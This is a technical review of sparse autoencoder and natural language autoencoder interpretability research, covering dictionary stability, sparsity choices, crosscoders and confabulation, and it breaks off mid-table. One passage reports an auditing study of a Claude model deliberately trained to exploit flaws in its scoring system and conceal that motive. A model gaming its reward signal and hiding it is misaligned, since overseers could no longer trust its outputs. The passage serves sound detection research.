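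Splitting can continue as long as the dictionary grows. Suppose an input activates two orthogonal latents at strengths 3 and 4, for an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent that points in the input's direction needs an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, which lowers the penalty to 5. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest L1 penalty has one for every distinct direction in the data. The number of latents for a topic therefore reflects the size of the dictionary as well as the distinctions the network makes. Splitting is also not evidence that the network lacks general concepts, because the objective would split even a hierarchy that the network encodes.

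Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. On the kind of web text used to train the SAE, none of the 14 million or so pairs of latents broke the rule. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The theory describes ideal dictionaries and doesn't account for the limits of a real SAE's encoder, but the test is a quick way to detect that a dictionary no longer suits the data.

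Sparsity can also produce latents for combinations of features. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE that explicitly learns hierarchies, looks for signs of this by measuring how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's. A high average similarity suggests that several latents carry the same information.

### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a dictionary learns wrong features when L0, the average number of active latents per input, is set to a wrong value. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between fewer active latents and a better reconstruction.

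Suppose an input contains A and possibly B, but only one latent can be used. If B accompanies A half the time, omitting it gives an average squared error of 0.5. Adding ½b to the direction for A reduces the error to 0.25, because the reconstruction is then off by ½ whether or not B is present. The decoder is again learning a conditional mean, which is also why a decoder trained on pixel error produces blurry pictures. The resulting latent seems to represent A but also contains some of B.

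Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the common feature, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the features tended to exclude each other instead, this component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

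A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so choosing the one with the better reconstruction would have meant choosing the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training moves away from it.

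Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents remained correct. Lowering L0 to 11 during training fixed the mixing, but an SAE that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

Bal's experiment shows the drawback of a high L0 more clearly. The network represented 22 features, with only about one active in a typical input. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

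| SAE | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, strong penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1, weaker penalty | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The TopK SAE with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest features. At about four active latents, TopK had better reconstruction than L1 and recovered more features.

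For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the latents' directions are to one another, because mixing features makes the directions more alike. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low.

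An L0 of 200 may not suit every purpose, although the case against low values is strong. In one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter latents in the same model had their best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, though that test scored one latent at a time and the newer test combined several. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, which could explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK at high L0.

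### The shape of concept each encoder can isolate

The sparsity rule also restricts which inputs can activate a latent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe this step as a projection, which replaces the scores v with the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have no more than k positive entries. JumpReLU with threshold θ combines two projections:

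ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ).

H is a step function that maps each score to 0 or 1. The sum equals v above the threshold and zero below it.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent must also have one of the k highest scores. Ignoring the offsets, doubling the representation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the ranking depends on the representation's direction rather than its length. TopK also selects the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

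| Encoder | Region that activates a latent | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | Separable by a flat boundary, with any number of dimensions |
| TopK | Pyramids that open outwards | Separable by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Flexible region around a point | Separable by distance, with any number of dimensions |

To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues first placed six clusters of points around the origin of a plane, alternately at distances of 1 and 3. The three near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so no straight line can separate a near cluster from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents achieved a perfect F1 score on a far cluster but no more than about 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents scored similarly on near and far clusters, but not very well on either.

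Another experiment used clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. A TopK SAE with k = 8 could therefore describe the 6-dimensional cluster well but not the others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and nearly always explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance.

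The researchers designed SpaDE to handle both problems. It gives each latent a prototype, a point in the space of representations, and measures the squared distance from h to every prototype. It then multiplies the negated squared distances by a learned factor and projects the result onto the set of non-negative activations that sum to 1. If the factor is 1 and the squared distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3, the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the squared distances are instead 0.1, 1.6 and 2.4, only the latent with the nearest prototype is active. The number of active latents can therefore vary with the input.

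SpaDE isolated both near and far clusters perfectly. It also had the best single latents in tests on two trained networks, a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts, and the image encoder DINOv2, with ten classes of photograph. These results support the claim that the encoder determines which concepts an SAE can isolate. They do not show that SpaDE is the best choice in general, because all the tests used mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a design based on distance. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised latents.

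The experiments also test latents one at a time. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a group of ReLU latents can isolate more concepts than any single one. If a concept counts as present only when every latent in the group is active, several flat boundaries can enclose a cluster that no single boundary could separate from the other points. But the enclosed region never has holes or dents, so the group still fails if points from other concepts lie among those of the target concept.

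### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts have no single direction. Days of the week form a loop, and temperatures and years form curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied these shapes, called manifolds, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the model's activations gradually from the typical position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", its predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

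An SAE can represent a loop, such as the days of the week, in several ways. If the loop lies in a plane, a small group of latents whose directions span the plane can describe every day, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the loop, for example one for each day. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges represent the loop together, and no small group describes all of it.

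L0, the number of latents active on each input, affects how well an SAE captures shapes in the data. In artificial data made from circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes were split across unrelated groups, and with more, they became diluted.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations, including L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, describing a concept well took far more latents than the concept had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. For days of the week, TopK divided the space by angle and L1 used flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues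 had predicted.

A good reconstruction therefore preserves the curve, but a reader of the list sees only separate detectors for Wednesday and Thursday. To recover the whole curve, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another, after accounting for how often each was active and for its links to other latents. This method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group they had not known about, for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. The researchers consider the grouping unreliable and call it a workaround until better tools exist.

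Curved concepts may also help explain why separately trained SAEs learn different latents, since a curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways.

### Latents confirmed by intervention

Despite these distortions, SAEs have found features that networks use. In the experiment on "short", one SAE latent out of about 16,000 carried first-letter information for that word, and removing it changed the model's answer. Hindupur and colleagues cite work by Templeton, Durmus and others that found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, flattering phrases and Hebrew script. Dorrell credits the same work with showing that such latents can control a model's output.

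Steering a model through its latents does not always work well. Hindupur and colleagues mention studies in which prompting worked better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that many SAEs have too low an L0, so steering with one latent also activates the features mixed into it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that changing a single latent can move the representation off a curve and into a region the network does not normally use. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but if either is right, a latent that steers the model poorly could still represent a real feature.

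Bal's audit tested every recovered feature by removing or strengthening its latent and measuring the effect on the network's output. In a well-trained SAE for the artificial network, 20 of the 22 matched latents were active when their feature was present and affected the output when removed. In a poorly trained one, only five of 22 met both conditions. Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2 small and found sufficiently close matches for only seven, six of which passed the intervention test. This is encouraging for the latents that matched, but seven is a very small sample.

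Some of the failures occurred because the artificial network stored certain pairs of features in exactly opposite directions, d and −d. A similarity score that ignores the sign matches both features to a latent with direction d. But the feature at −d gives that latent a negative value, which becomes zero, so the latent is never active when the feature is present, and removing the latent has no effect. Subtracting the latent's direction from the representation still strengthens the feature precisely, so the latent can be used to control the feature even though a monitor that tracked only this latent would always miss it.

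## How far separately trained dictionaries agree

Two SAEs trained on the same activations, but from different random initial weights (seeds), often share only some of their latents. If a dictionary lists the features that the network uses, the two SAEs should learn the same latents.

### Matching latents across seeds

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore matches latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The paper runs the algorithm once on the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active, and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity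 of at least 0.7 in each.

This is a fairly lenient test, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Even so, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents, although they were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

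Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted when the latent would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the latent's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably have missed this latent.

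The overlap shrank when the dictionary had more latents or a TopK SAE kept more of them active, and it grew with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between GPT-2 seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

As dictionaries get larger, the number of latents they share can grow even as the percentage falls. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two dictionaries of 512 latents matched on 470 of them (92%). Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents matched on 17,856 (54%), leaving nearly 15,000 unmatched.

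High agreement can also be misleading when dictionaries share a starting point. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to points derived from the training data, appeared to learn much more stable dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this result to every run starting with the same decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed. Matches between its layers may partly reflect that shared start. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training change that increases agreement between different seeds, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

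### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). The researchers tested completeness and atomicity with SAEs of different sizes, including eight for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents.

One test of completeness added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Adding a latent for a feature that the smaller dictionary misses removes the resulting error, but if the dictionary already reconstructs the feature at its correct strength of 1, the extra latent raises the strength to 2 and creates an error. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so they supplied new information. In a dictionary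 of 1,536 latents, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

To test whether an SAE's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

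The breakdown into parts is approximate, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity rule, so its parts are no more certain to be basic units than the original latents. But the parts closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which supports the view that large dictionaries often combine features that smaller ones list separately.

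Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their evidence makes it hard to treat any single dictionary as a full inventory of a network's features, but many latents could still recur in dictionaries of different sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 73% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all the larger dictionaries.

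### Which latents recur

An overall percentage does not show whether every latent is somewhat unreliable or some are much more reliable than others. To measure latents individually, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per input. They chose one SAE as a reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95, counting a match whenever another latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent's estimated reappearance probability is

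p̂ = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95.

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in no more than 5%. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's percentages, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

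Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They did this because unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. These results are averages over ordinary text, and a rare latent could matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it.

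Unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. Longer training did not eliminate the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Different directions in the same plane

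Latents can be unstable for reasons other than noise. In a plane, one SAE might have latents pointing east and north, while another has latents pointing north-east and north-west. To reach a point 3 units east and 4 units north, the first SAE uses activations of 3 and 4. The second uses about 4.95 for north-east and 0.71 for north-west. Both reconstruct the point perfectly with two latents, and both pairs span the plane, but the pairs share no direction.

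In this drawing, the nearest directions are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71, which just counts as a match. In three dimensions, there may be no matches at all. For example, the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as the three axes, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis. Real SAEs allow even more possible dictionaries. Their activations cannot be negative, so two perpendicular latents reach only a quarter of the plane, and a dictionary needs extra latents to cover the rest.

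The drawing also suggests one reason why L1 SAEs are more stable. Under TopK, the two descriptions of the point are equally sparse because each uses two latents. The L1 penalty, however, is 7 for the first and 5.66 for the second. Over a whole dataset, such differences can favour one set of directions, which makes separate runs more likely to find that set. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of sparsity rules fits this explanation.

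| Rule | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

L1 was more stable than TopK even when the two explained about as much variance, with 91 active latents for L1 and 32 for TopK, so poorer reconstruction alone does not explain L1's advantage. A stable dictionary can still be incorrect, because a penalty that shrinks or merges features can do so in the same way in every run.

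To test the idea of a shared plane, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Separately trained SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly each time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59–65% of the layer's total compared with 80–81%. The main directions of this subspace in one SAE also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well, but two random subspaces of this size would overlap considerably too. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the next. The unstable latents therefore seem to lie in a similar region across SAEs, although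 Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that broad groups of related latents may be more consistent than individual ones.

### A pooled dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the agreement between seeds to build a new dictionary. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities, and trained the result briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than a randomly initialized one trained for the same time.

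On standard tests, the pooled dictionary scored slightly better than an ordinary TopK SAE on the quality of its latents' descriptions (0.850 vs. 0.818) and on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 vs. 0.656). It did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing concepts from the network. Pooling avoids the loss of reconstruction quality that comes with L1, but requires training several SAEs. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help with reconstruction.

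### Dictionaries for random networks

An SAE can score well on reconstruction and automatic interpretability without finding features the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, both scores were similar to those for trained models. As in the RCDM test on an untrained image network, random weights still give different inputs different activations, so a latent can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

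Gerasimov and colleagues' version of this experiment shows that a latent's stability across seeds is better evidence of learned structure than how easy the latent is to describe. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

### SAEs with random parts

A different control keeps the trained network but prevents the SAE from learning fully. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such baselines, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

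- A frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps random encoder vectors, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several tests. In the interpretability test, a language model used a description of a latent to predict which texts would activate that latent. The probing test measured how well a single latent could detect a concept such as positive sentiment. In the causal editing test, the researchers tried to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, by changing latents, without altering other facts, such as the language its people speak.

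With BatchTopK and 160 active latents, the trained SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for probing and 0.72 for editing. The best baseline for each test scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73 respectively, but no single baseline matched the trained SAEs on all three tests.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
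| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing scores are the most worrying because, with 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Finding a latent that detects sentiment is therefore weak evidence that the SAE isolated sentiment.

However, Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. In 30 comparisons on three layers of two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

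The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems. The researchers calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Raising the required cosine with the starting point to 0.95 lowered this maximum to 0.31. Probing then scored 0.637 and editing 0.681, so the tests remain fairly easy to pass even under the tighter constraint.

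This experiment also offers a possible explanation for the differences between seeds. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most of its directions had barely moved from their starting points. If an SAE can reconstruct well without moving its directions far, its final dictionary may retain much of its random initialization.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, using artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active, to match the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which learns a nested series of dictionaries) recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features,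 all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

TopK's success shows that recovery is possible, but its advantage did not carry over to real activations. There, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again came close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

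### One dictionary for two models

Differences between seeds make it harder to compare two models. If a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, a latent found in only one dictionary may reflect the random initialization rather than the chat training. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single dictionary trained on both models.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single set of latent activations fⱼ. Each latent has a separate direction for each model, and the reconstructions are

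ĥ_base = b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base,

ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat.

If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is no more than a fifth as long as its chat direction. In the original crosscoder design, the penalty for sparsity is proportional to

Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖).

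This L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model in two ways. One is shrinkage, which also affects ordinary L1 SAEs. With the earlier penalty weight of 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model comes out at 0.8 and 0, so the dictionary no longer shows it in the base model.

The other, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, splits a shared feature into two latents. If the feature has strength 1 in both models, one shared latent has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together have the same total penalty, so L1 doesn't favor either arrangement. BatchTopK counts active latents, so it favors the single shared latent over the pair. It also doesn't penalize the length of a direction, which removes the cause of the shrinkage.

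To detect false chat-only latents, the researchers measured how strongly each latent's chat direction appeared in each model's activations when the latent was active. They then divided the strength in the base model by the strength in the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They counted a latent as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6, and repeated the test on other pairs of models.

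| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

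BatchTopK can produce a shorter list without finding fewer genuine differences. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 most chat-specific latents from each Gemma crosscoder and found that 301 from BatchTopK had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 from L1. BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in both models over one that reduces it by 1 in a single model.

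The researchers then added groups of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the latents capture what chat training changed, this should narrow the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents into halves by how chat-specific their directions appeared. Early in a response, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half only 6%. With L1, the more specific half did no better than the other. Both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap when every latent was used, so they captured a similar amount of the difference between the models. But in the L1 crosscoder, how chat-specific a latent appeared was a much more misleading guide to which latents accounted for that difference.

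The chat-only latents found with BatchTopK included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal. Even these may not be new concepts, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations.

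## Decoders that describe activations in words

A sparse dictionary returns a list of latents that someone still has to interpret. A language-model decoder does this interpretation itself and describes the activation in sentences. It also brings a strong prior, because a language model learns in training what usually follows from a text. Suppose that an activation encodes only that a passage concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty. Such passages tend to name kings and cite court annals, so a decoder trained on many of them can easily write that this one mentions King Jungjong. Unlike an image decoder, a text decoder could leave the king out, but the texts it learned from are full of names and quotations, so its descriptions tend to include them.

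### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation vector into a short English text and then rebuilds the vector from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs trained for three of Anthropic's Claude language models.

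The first part, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token (a word or part of a word). The activation vector, rescaled to a suitable length, replaces the numbers that normally represent this token. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets of text, as it would continue any other prompt.

The second part, the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ. The researchers scale all vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so the error depends only on the angle θ between the original and the reconstruction:

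‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

As with the SigLIP decoder, the text therefore cannot be rewarded for anything that the model stores only in a vector's length.

An unmodified copy of the model responds with nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never seen one there. The researchers therefore gave the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the model's internal state, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After the warm start, the explained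 variance was typically 0.3–0.4.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions with a low reconstruction error. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. If three of them have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes text like the third more likely, whether or not it is true. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its warm-start writing style. Explained variance rose to 0.6–0.8. The reconstruction objective does not require readable text, and some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while their explained variance rose.

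### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked only about half the time.

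This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model. It is weaker evidence about the verbaliser, since anyone who guessed the rhyme could have written both texts. The vector might also just make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this second problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference between the resulting vectors, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the original state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain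 outputs.

A case from Anthropic's safety testing is more persuasive because it led to evidence outside the NLA, in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and later found such examples.

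Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor had to find this motive without seeing the training data. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. SAEs, which decode the same activations, revealed individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive. The layer also mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the habits but not the scoring system.

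### How often the descriptions are false

One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such confabulations by having another Claude model check the claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the original text.

| Kind of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as Korean historical records | 64% |
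| Entity, such as a named king | 28% |
| Detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the text, as we would expect if the activation supplies the theme and the language model's prior supplies many of the specifics. The researchers advise reading descriptions for their themes, and they place more trust in claims that recur at several tokens, which were more often true. But they could check only claims about the text, and they have no similar way to check a claim about what Claude believes.

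Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. This figure may overstate how many claims were false, because a correct statement about what the model was going to write next could also count as unsupported. But some claims were plainly wrong. When a passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description correctly indicated that the passage was about a real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

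The same descriptions still allowed another language model, given only a description, to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased along with explained variance.

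### Starting from false descriptions

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, that tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries used for its warm start. One NLA started from ordinary summaries by Claude. For another, the experimenters told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. Claude judged a claim plausible if it was true of the text, and could give partial credit.

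| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
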